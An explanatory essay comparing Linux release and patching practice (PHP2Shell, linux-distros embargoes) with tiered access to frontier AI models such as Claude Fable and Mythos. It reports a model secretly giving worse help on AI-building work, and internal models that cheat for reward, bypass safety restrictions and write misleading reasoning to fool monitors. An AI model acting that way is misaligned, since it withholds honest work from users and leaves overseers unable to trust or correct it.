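An old version also needs repairs, and its supplier can miss some. *Vendor Kernels, Bugs and Stability* (CIQ, 2024) reports more than 4,500 upstream fixes to code in the RHEL 8.8 kernel that Red Hat had not backported. CIQ had a commercial interest in the result, as it sells support for a rival to RHEL, and many of the bugs were probably harmless to most customers. A distributor may also leave out a fix deliberately because the change carries its own risk. Even so, the number suggests that a frozen kernel accumulates known faults, however carefully its supplier selects the fixes.

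Fixes can be faulty. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) covered more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. About 7% of the fixes did not completely fix the vulnerability, and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way. These were mostly upstream fixes, so the figures are not error rates for backports. A backport carries over any mistake in the original fix and may add others, although a distributor's extra review and testing may catch some of them.

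A customer who waits six months for a new feature therefore avoids its early faults, but waiting that long for a security fix leaves a vulnerability open. Once the fix is public, attackers can study it to find the vulnerability.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. One flaw involved the limit on how much memory a request may use. If a request reached the limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave some of its internal data incomplete and later treat it as valid. An attacker could trigger this with a specially prepared file upload.

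Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. Millions of servers had used the code in that time, which was far longer than any distributor would hold back a release for testing. Slow distributions were not protected by shipping older software. AlmaLinux, a free enterprise distribution compatible with RHEL, had affected versions of PHP in all three of its supported major releases.

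Fixing a fault can also be difficult. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says a developer found the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing a different problem that an outside audit had found. Nobody then knew a practical way to attack it. Each possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking compatibility or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure". In terms of the soak-time model, someone had seen the fault, but users weren't protected until it was fixed.

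AI helped change the situation. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to take over a server through the memory problem. Whittaker noted that Calif had used AI in its work. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. On 24 August a third company, Wiz, reported further ways to attack it.

The model's constant rate describes such a year poorly. With 20,000 users, the harder fault in the table would stay hidden for an average of 137 years. If AI tools made discovery a thousand times more likely, the average would fall to 50 days, and it would fall at the same time for every old version that contained the fault. Discoveries may also cluster, because defenders and attackers can point similar tools at the same code. A ten-week embargo is riskier if someone else could find the flaw in that time.

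*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reports on the PHP flaws, quotes Amazon as saying that an attacker tried to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. The target was a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attacks. Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. The flaws' identifying numbers began to circulate online on 20 October, and by early the next morning several attack programs existed.

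### How enterprise distributions patched PHP

Upstream released its fixes as PHP 8.2.35, 8.3.36, 8.4.27 and 8.5.12, which users of those four series could install immediately. Most enterprise distributors had to backport the fixes while attack programs were already circulating. On the day of the release, AlmaLinux told users in *php2shell (CVE-2026-109618, CVE-2026-109619)* (2026) that its team was still backporting and expected to have packages ready for testing later that day. It suggested temporary measures until then.

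CloudLinux, which sells Linux software to web-hosting companies, published a detailed record of its own work in *Critical PHP vulnerabilities CVE-2026-109618 / CVE-2026-109619* (2026). PHP's fixes were due at 14:00 UTC, and the record shows CloudLinux's first repaired packages at 14:39. By 20:55, the company had released fixes for all sixteen series from PHP 5.2 to PHP 8.5 in one of its two product lines. The PHP project had fixed only the newest four, so customers on the other twelve, including users of PHP 5.2.17 from 2011, depended on backports.

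Seven hours is quick for so many versions. CloudLinux had also begun blocking known attacks with firewall rules that morning, though it warned that the rules were not a complete fix. Its work shows that a slow channel can deliver a fix quickly in an emergency if its supplier has enough people to adapt it. But maintainers are receiving more and more reports from AI tools, including through programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and 21 October and also handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

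Customers could also find it hard to tell whether they were safe. CloudLinux's repaired version of PHP 8.2 was still numbered 8.2.34, although upstream had fixed the flaws in 8.2.35, so customers had to look for the fix in the package's list of changes. Systems set to install only security updates missed some of the new packages at first, because CloudLinux had not yet published the data that marked them as security updates. Administrators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the right package and whether it had been installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

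For most customers of a maintained distribution, a few hours' delay probably did little harm. Attackers made many attempts, but Whittaker reported that mass break-ins had largely not happened. The flaws were hard to exploit, and the biggest hosting companies had received the fixes privately before the public release. Some attacks succeeded. One researcher recorded a break-in on a decoy server, and the security firm Dream Research found signs that an attacker had combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in the Linux kernel to take full control of 25 servers.

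The greater danger was to old versions that nobody repaired, because a slow channel is safe to stay on only while someone keeps fixing it. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. LinuxServer.io's *PHP CVE-2026-109618/109619* (2026) announced that the project had updated its current container images, which are ready-made packages of an application and everything it needs. It would not backport the fixes to older images, so users who had chosen to stay on one kept the flaws.

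PHP's users had to update again four weeks later, on 19 November, when the project fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). This time, AlmaLinux offered repaired packages for all three of its major versions on the same day (*PHP 2026-11-19 security release*, 2026).

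## Who gets which version of a frontier model?

SUSE's paying customers eventually get much the same software as Tumbleweed users, only later. At first, AI developers staged their releases in a similar way. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly fluent paragraphs, but published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each version as soon as it came out, so the stages limited how capable a model the public had without giving some members of the public a better model than others.

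Researchers later described a wider range of options. In 2022, Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, in which a developer offers a model's capabilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and cut people off. In 2023, Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, set out a gradient of release from fully closed to fully open systems. Between them are staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API (an interface for other people's programs) and downloadable weights. The developer gives up some control with each step towards openness. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, both proposals address what a developer ships and through which interface, but not who should have a given capability. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began using application forms to help decide who gets access.

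### One model, two names

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that only partners in a new programme, Project Glasswing, could use the model, to look for and fix vulnerabilities in important software. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but it was much better than earlier models at turning a vulnerability into a working attack. When Anthropic tested this on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

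Anthropic had no plans to offer Mythos Preview to everyone. It expected other developers' models to have similar abilities before long, and it wanted defenders to have time to prepare. It eventually aimed to offer equally capable models widely, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers, and it intended to try those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create publicity, but thought the caution was justified in this case, partly because maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used download program, were already receiving many accurate AI-written bug reports.

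About two months later, in June, Anthropic released the next model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards removed, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. The two cost the same. They were a single model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted how quickly Anthropic had changed its position. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic attributed the change to better safeguards. The model itself had not become less dangerous. In testing, Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an attack for a publicly known vulnerability in the core of Windows.

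Some of the restrictions on Fable 5 at launch came from concerns about computing capacity rather than danger. Anthropic expected very high demand and wasn't sure it had enough capacity to meet it. Customers who paid by usage got full access at once. Subscribers would have the model at no extra cost until 22 June, and after that they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had capacity to spare.

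Anthropic has kept the two names since then, though it withdrew both models for a period in June. Version 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced version 5.2 on 9 November.

### What happens to a blocked request

Classifiers check every request to Fable. At the June launch, they covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers it instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice about the change.

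For Fable 5, the substitute was always Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a newer arrangement, in which most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Developers using the API must set up the substitution themselves.

Suppose a programmer asks Fable to redesign a login page and then to write an attack against one. Fable does the first task and, if the classifier works, the second is sent to Opus 4.8, which may still give a useful answer if the request was innocent. Anthropic considers this much better for users than a refusal. It also makes broad safeguards easier to tolerate, because a false alarm leaves the user with a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

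The method seems to have worked well in tests. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, as one would expect if the classifiers caught nearly all of those tasks. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. An external partner tried single harmful requests, some combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

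The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. A jailbreak matters more for Fable than for a weaker public model, because an attacker who gets past the classifiers reaches the same model that the vetted organisations use. The division between the two tiers is therefore only as reliable as the classifiers.

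Fable 5 originally had another restriction, which users could not see. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported that the model deliberately gave worse help with building highly capable AI, such as designing the systems used to train it. Developers and researchers objected strongly, and the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the restriction "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the rule so that Fable either refused such requests or passed them to a weaker model, and told the user in both cases.

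The secrecy was arguably worse than the restriction. Someone who unknowingly gets a worse answer may put a faulty design into use, whereas someone who knows that a safeguard has blocked a request can rephrase it, apply for more access or use another company's model. *Behold Mythos!* also objected to the visible version of the rule, because it hindered Anthropic's potential competitors, and compared it to Microsoft forbidding developers to write rival products on Windows. The distillation classifier also protects Anthropic's business, although the company has a safety argument for it, since a rival could copy much of Fable's ability into a new model and release that model without safeguards.

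### What the safeguards cost

In June, Anthropic said that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varied widely between users. An accountant might never trigger the safeguards, while a biologist would have triggered them constantly, since Fable 5 at first passed on most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic admitted that it had made the safeguards stricter than it would have liked in order to release the model sooner.

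Anthropic relaxed these restrictions over the following months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that the company had reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, but still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Professional biologists gained little, because Anthropic said that month that Fable would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in those fields would have to keep using Opus models. The change seems to have mostly helped people with ordinary medical or scientific questions.

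When version 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic had a commercial reason to reduce them. The founder of a company that routes requests among AI models told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

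For version 5.2, Anthropic published one direct comparison of the two forms of the model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks done on a computer, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-percentage-point gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

The small gap shows that the safeguards rarely interfere with this kind of science. It doesn't measure how much performance security testers lose, and their requests are much more likely to set off the classifiers. Anthropic reported scores for Mythos 5.2 but not Fable 5.2 on its two cybersecurity benchmarks and its protein design benchmark. On the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench, Mythos scored 76.3%, about nine points more than Opus 5.5 without safeguards, which scored 67.6%. Fable users whose requests are flagged get Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5.5, so they probably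 lose more than nine points.

### Who may use Mythos

At first, Anthropic itself chose who could use Mythos, in consultation with the US government. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for access through the Cyber Verification Program. The program previously covered only some Opus and Sonnet models and had one level of access, but it now has three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains what each level allows and what applicants must provide.

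Defense Access is the easiest to get. It covers work such as investigating break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Organisations can apply, and so can individuals with a paid plan, including independent researchers and people who hunt for bugs for rewards. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days.

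Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Unlike Defense Access, it allows them to develop exploits and offensive tools. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. It must also provide public information about its services and evidence of recent work, such as a client's reference. Anthropic asks for sources it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It aims to decide on applications within two weeks, but high demand has caused delays.

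Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and the networks that transfer money between banks. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no deadline. Applicants must show that they have permission to test these systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. The Home Office's test for nitric acid is similar. Running a power station is not enough to qualify, because Defense Access is sufficient for most operators.

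An approved organisation may give Red Team Access to up to 75 people and Specialized Access to up to 25. Defense Access has no default limit. In the developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and if the organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces in the console lose access until it removes someone.

Much of the programme concerns the security of the customer's own accounts. Anyone who steals an approved account also gets its permissions. Organisations with Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They must also replace their API keys, the secret codes that let programs use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will need a form of authentication that a fake website cannot capture, and the programme will no longer allow long-lived keys. The two higher levels also require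 background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic.

Anthropic takes part of this on trust, because organisations only have to attest that the controls are in place. It relies on monitoring to detect abuse afterwards, and can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a violation. Some uses, such as extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage, remain forbidden to everyone.

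By default, an approved organisation may use the model only on its own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use it for client work needs separate approval for each service it offers, and may give clients only finished results that its staff have reviewed.

Under the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may turn an organisation down if defence is not its main business or if Anthropic cannot confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether somebody could force the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Members of Project Glasswing did not need a new review to move to Specialized Access for the models available at the time.

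Outsiders can now infer less about a user's permissions from the name "Mythos" than they could in April. A bug hunter with Defense Access and an organisation with Specialized Access can both use Mythos 5.2, but the classifiers block the bug hunter from some tasks that the organisation may do. The programme also leaves the biology safeguards in place. Someone who wants to use Mythos for drug research has to apply through the separate Life Sciences Verification Program. That program developed from an earlier plan to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. In effect, Anthropic can adjust each group of safeguards for each group of users.

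This group is also much wider than the original partners. In April, only organisations responsible for some of the world's most important software could use a Mythos model. By November, an independent researcher with a Pro subscription could apply, although using Mythos on that plan requires extra credits. The newest Mythos model was more capable than the first, so the expansion depended on safeguards and vetting rather than on the models becoming less dangerous.

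### Results without access to the model

Anthropic also lets some customers benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's code for vulnerabilities, could run on Mythos 5. A customer on an Enterprise plan selects the code, Mythos scans it in the background, and the customer gets a list of findings, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. A person must review and approve every fix before anyone can apply it.

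Anthropic reasons that direct access is riskiest because a malicious user can keep trying to steer the model towards something harmful. Someone who can only press "scan" has far fewer opportunities to do that. Anthropic is also helping security firms build Mythos into their own products for the same reason.

The restriction does not remove the risk entirely, because a list of vulnerabilities is useful to an attacker as well as to the code's owner. This is presumably why Claude Security is meant only for code that the customer owns. It is still a useful option between full access and none. A hospital, for example, may not need to chat with a model that is expert in hacking, but it does need to know which of its systems are vulnerable.

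### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started vetting cybersecurity users in February, two months before Mythos Preview appeared. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described a pilot programme based on identity and trust, which OpenAI launched alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. These measures could also hinder legitimate security work, and the programme was meant to reduce that problem for people OpenAI had reason to trust.

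OpenAI illustrated the difficulty with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to repair a program or a thief who has stolen the code. No classifier can reliably distinguish the two from the text alone. Information about the user helps, but it is also imperfect evidence, since an employee of a respected security firm can commit a crime.

Users with trusted access still had to follow OpenAI's usage rules, which forbid stealing data, creating or spreading malware and testing systems without permission. Researchers and teams who needed more capable or more permissive models could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work. It expected several companies to soon offer models with strong hacking skills, some with open weights, and wanted defenders to benefit first.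 If it is right, vetting mainly gives defenders a head start, because other people will soon be able to get the same ability elsewhere.

By June, according to Axios, OpenAI was giving unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. It now has a cybersecurity variant, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic lists that variant at 61% on CyScenarioBench, well below Mythos 5.2, but the two scores come from different sets of tasks, so they do not show which model is better.

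OpenAI has a special access programme for life-science research. Customers ask their account representative for an application, and OpenAI then reviews the organisation's governance, its biosafety and security controls, and its intended use of the model. Approved users get more detailed answers about dual-use subjects, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors these users for abuse. It is sensible to consider a laboratory's safety procedures as well as the researcher's identity, because a well-meaning scientist can still let a dangerous organism escape.

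### Google's temporary tier

Google's restriction of Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders was simpler and lasted only thirteen days. The defenders got the model early, and their advantage ended when everyone else got it.

This puts Google's approach between the staged release of GPT-2 and Anthropic's scheme. OpenAI first gave the whole public a weaker GPT-2, whereas Google first gave a small group its strong model. Both companies let their restrictions expire. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos has no planned end, so members of the public will not get the model without its safeguards just by waiting.

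Thirteen days may have been useful for finding problems with Google's guardrails, but it gave defenders little time to find and repair vulnerabilities, since CloudLinux and others needed considerable effort to distribute fixes for just two flaws in PHP. A longer restricted period would have helped defenders more but would also have kept the model from many people with harmless uses for it.

### Models that stay inside the company

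The smallest group of users is the developer's own employees. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The report relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' discussions. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models, which had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

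The public has seen some of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results.

According to Mills, staff worried about two problems in particular. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models become better at getting the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety restrictions. Researchers also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write before they act, but the most advanced internal models sometimes left out this reasoning or wrote a misleading version.

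These problems differ from the ones the Cyber Verification Program addresses. Checking a customer's photo ID helps if the danger is a malicious customer, but it does nothing about a model that misbehaves while an honest person is using it. Classifiers that look for harmful requests may not help much either, because the request could be innocent.

Some employees thought researchers could solve the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to reserve future frontier models for internal use, perhaps giving outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. Claude Security already works similarly on a smaller scale.

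OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company was also responsible for how it trained and used models internally. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. In their replies, neither company denied having much stronger models than it had released.

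Mills noted that unreleased models had caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but employees may connect it to important systems or let it help develop its successor, and outsiders are less likely to discover problems. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. A company that gains a great deal from using its best model has a reason to keep using it even if it judges the model too dangerous to sell.

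*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a limit above its highest tier for this case, a level of capability beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access arrangement. The Anthropic and OpenAI tiers described here include no such limit, and determine who may use a model once it exists.

The table lists the main tiers and when each arrangement began. For the two rows marked "reported", the date is when the press described the arrangement.

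| Company | Model or programme | Safeguards | User group | Conditions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Flagged cybersecurity and biology requests go to weaker models | Public | Paid plan or payment by usage | 9 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2, Defense Access | Relaxed for defensive security work | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, description of work; account security for organisations | 9 November 2026 |
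| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2, Red Team Access | Also relaxed for authorised attacks and exploit development | Testing firms and in-house teams, up to 75 people each | Proof of expertise, background checks, stricter account security | 9 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2, Specialized Access | Relaxed further for tests of critical infrastructure | Specialist teams, up to 25 people each | As for Red Team Access, plus proof of need and a review with the US government | 9 November 2026 |
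| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2, Life Sciences Verification Program | Adjusted for biology research | Life-science researchers | Application and vetting | 9 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Security with Mythos 5 | Users get findings and suggested fixes, with no direct use of Mythos | Enterprise customers | Only for code the customer owns | 21 August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber, launched with GPT-5.3-Codex | Fewer obstacles to legitimate security work | Trusted security users | Evidence of identity and trustworthiness | 5 February 2026 |
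| OpenAI | Unrestricted cyber-capable models | Lifted for cybersecurity | Vetted researchers, government and corporate partners | Vetting by OpenAI | June 2026 (reported) |
| OpenAI | Special access for life-science research | More detail on dual-use subjects; weapons still blocked | Approved research organisations | Review of biosafety, security and intended use | Not stated |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, first stage | Guardrails still in development | Selected cybersecurity defenders | Selection by Google | October 2026, for about two weeks |
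| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, general release | Guardrails for general use | Public | None by profession | November 2026 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Unreleased internal models | Internal controls, which staff consider inadequate for release | The companies' own staff | Employment and internal rules | November 2026 (reported) |

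## Why does the public come first at SUSE and later at AI companies?

SUSE lets anyone run its newest code because the main danger is a defect, which mostly harms the people who chose to run that code. AI companies restrict some abilities at first because the main danger is misuse, which harms other people. A larger group of users finds defects sooner, but it also contains more attackers.

Someone who wants the newest Linux kernel can install Tumbleweed today, while a cautious bank stays on SLE and waits. Anthropic releases hacking capabilities in the opposite order. Vetted defenders got the least restricted version of Mythos first, and the public later got Fable, which has safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the abilities a security team needs to find and fix a vulnerability can also help an attacker exploit it.

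The reversal applies only to dangerous abilities. For ordinary improvements, AI companies use much the same order as SUSE and offer preview models to any customer who will accept some instability.

### Defects, misuse and the number of users

Suppose a new version of a photo program sometimes deletes pictures. An early user may lose an album but will probably complain, and the developers can then fix the fault before most people install it. Another thousand early users make it more likely that somebody notices the fault in time. All of them can keep copies of their pictures or stay on the old version.

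Suppose a new AI model can write working attacks on other people's computers. The victims did not choose to use the model, and staying on an older one does not protect them. An attacker who finds that the model is good at this has no reason to tell anyone.

A larger group of users is more likely to include a malicious one. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, a group of 100 contains 0.001 malicious users on average and a group of a million contains 10. The probability that a group of *N* has at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*N*, which is about 0.1% for the small group and over 99.99% for the large one.

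Careful vetting lowers the rate of malicious users, but the size of the group still matters. If checks turned away nine out of ten malicious applicants, a million approved users would still include about one. The rate before vetting may also be higher, because a model with fewer safeguards is especially attractive to people who want to misuse it. Anthropic's partner programme for Mythos, Project Glasswing, had grown to about 200 organisations by the summer. If each had used all 25 places that Specialized Access now allows, the programme would have had 5,000 users, including an average of 0.05 malicious ones at the original rate.

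These numbers alone do not justify a restriction, because the million users also include about 999,990 honest ones. Let *p* be the share of malicious users, *b* the benefit from each honest user and *h* the harm from each malicious one. The expected net benefit of *N* users is *N*[(1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*]. Its sign does not depend on *N*, so a model that is worth giving to 100 people picked at random is also worth giving to a million. If *p* is one in 100,000, the net benefit is positive unless an attacker does at least about 100,000 times as much harm as an honest user does good. Help with writing emails easily passes that test, but help with breaking into hospitals may not.

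The case for letting defenders go first therefore depends on who they are and what they do with the time. Someone who maintains a web browser can use the model to protect everyone who runs it, so *b* is far larger than for a random user. Each vulnerability that defenders fix also lowers *h*, because later attackers have one fewer to exploit. If defenders fix little, *h* falls little, and the delay mostly just keeps the public from using the model.

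### Faulty servers and hacking tools

Software is arguably not so different. A defect can harm many people who never chose the software. An attacker who broke into a Tumbleweed server through the xz backdoor could have read the data of the server's users, most of whom had probably never heard of Tumbleweed. Linux distributors also give attack tools to the public. Kali, one of the distributions that shipped the backdoored xz, is a free collection of programs for scanning networks, cracking passwords and breaking into systems, and anyone can download it without proving their identity.

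The first half of the objection is right about the harm, but a company that runs a faulty server usually suffers along with its customers, so it has a reason to install the fix. Once it does, the danger from that fault is mostly over. An attacker, by contrast, wants the harm to happen and can look for another fault after one is repaired. More early users also help protect third parties from an accidental defect, because someone is likely to notice it sooner.

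The comparison with Kali is harder to answer, because its tools are dual-use, like AI models, and open access to them seems to have worked tolerably well. One difference is how much skill the user needs. A network scanner can show that a server runs an old program, but the user still has to know how to break into it, and few people can find a new vulnerability and write an attack for it. Anthropic's announcement of the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), argues that AI models have sharply reduced the expertise, cost and effort this takes. Another difference is that Kali's tools have been public for years, so removing them now would hurt defenders more than attackers. The same could become true of today's restricted models once equally capable ones are available without restrictions.

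The difference is therefore one of degree, and it depends on what the product can do rather than on whether it is an AI model. A weak model that explains what a firewall does is less dangerous than a good password cracker, so it would make little sense to vet the model's users and not the password cracker's merely because the model is AI.

### How Linux distributors keep a secret

Linux distributors also reverse their usual public-first order when openness would help attackers. The details of an unrepaired vulnerability are about as useful to attackers as to defenders, so under an embargo distributors get them before the public does. Much of this early sharing happens on linux-distros, a private mailing list for the security teams of Linux distributions. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the list's rules.

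Suppose a researcher finds a serious flaw in a library that many distributions ship. The researcher should normally tell the library's developers first, so that a fix is ready or nearly ready. The researcher then sends a message, preferably encrypted, to the private list linux-distros and proposes a date for making the flaw public. The list's members prepare and test their packages. On the agreed date, the researcher must post the flaw to a public list, oss-security, with enough detail for people outside the private list to fix it. If the researcher has written a working attack, they may hold it back, but the policy encourages them to publish it within 1 to 30 days.

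The embargo can last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. Low-severity flaws should go straight to the public list. If a fix is already in a public repository, the flaw generally counts as public, because an attacker could work it out from the fix. The 14-day limit covers only the distributors' share of the work. The PHP flaws took ten weeks from first report to release because the developers had to agree on a fix and write it.

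Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect the systems on which those users' security depends. They may tell colleagues whose help they need for that work, but not the rest of their company or their customers. They may not ship a fix before the disclosure date, even without explaining it. A member who leaks something must tell the reporter and the list at once, then investigate how far the leak went.

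The conditions for joining are public, and so is the discussion of each application. A distribution must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's record of fixing security flaws within ten days of their becoming public. Openwall's reason for the second condition is that a week or two of advance notice hardly helps users if their distributor takes much longer to fix a flaw. A distribution that only rebuilds another's packages needs a convincing reason to know early. Someone already on the list, or an outsider with years of activity on oss-security, must vouch for the applicant.

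In May 2025 the list had 21 members, including SUSE, Red Hat, Debian and Ubuntu. Members are expected to share the work, and SUSE was the backup for two tasks. One was to keep flaws that affect only Linux on the Linux list, not a wider list that also includes systems such as FreeBSD. The other was to watch public mailing lists and code repositories for signs that a secret had leaked or that someone else had found the same flaw.

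Embargoes are also why SUSE sometimes releases an urgent security fix to SLE customers before Tumbleweed users, reversing its usual order.

### Project Glasswing as a larger embargo

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 for a similar reason, to let defenders repair important software before attackers had models as good as Mythos Preview. It named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that about 150 more organisations would join the original 50 or so.

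Some of the first flaws that Mythos Preview found had gone unnoticed through years of public use. One in OpenBSD was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a computer by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and lay in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Another decade of public use probably wouldn't have revealed such flaws, so finding them is a task well suited to a capable model in the hands of defenders.

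Both linux-distros and Glasswing give people who can repair software something dangerous before everyone else gets it, and allow them to use it only for defence. However, a linux-distros member receives the details of one flaw, usually with a fix on the way, and those details stay secret for two weeks at most. A Glasswing partner received a tool that could find thousands of flaws, none of which came with a fix, and Anthropic set no end date for the restriction.

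Anthropic also applies an ordinary embargo to each flaw it reports. Its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the usual convention of publishing the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released before then. Developers get much more time than distributors do on the linux-distros list, but the developers often have to write the patch from scratch.

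### What the partners and volunteers fixed

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped uncover over 100,000 vulnerabilities.

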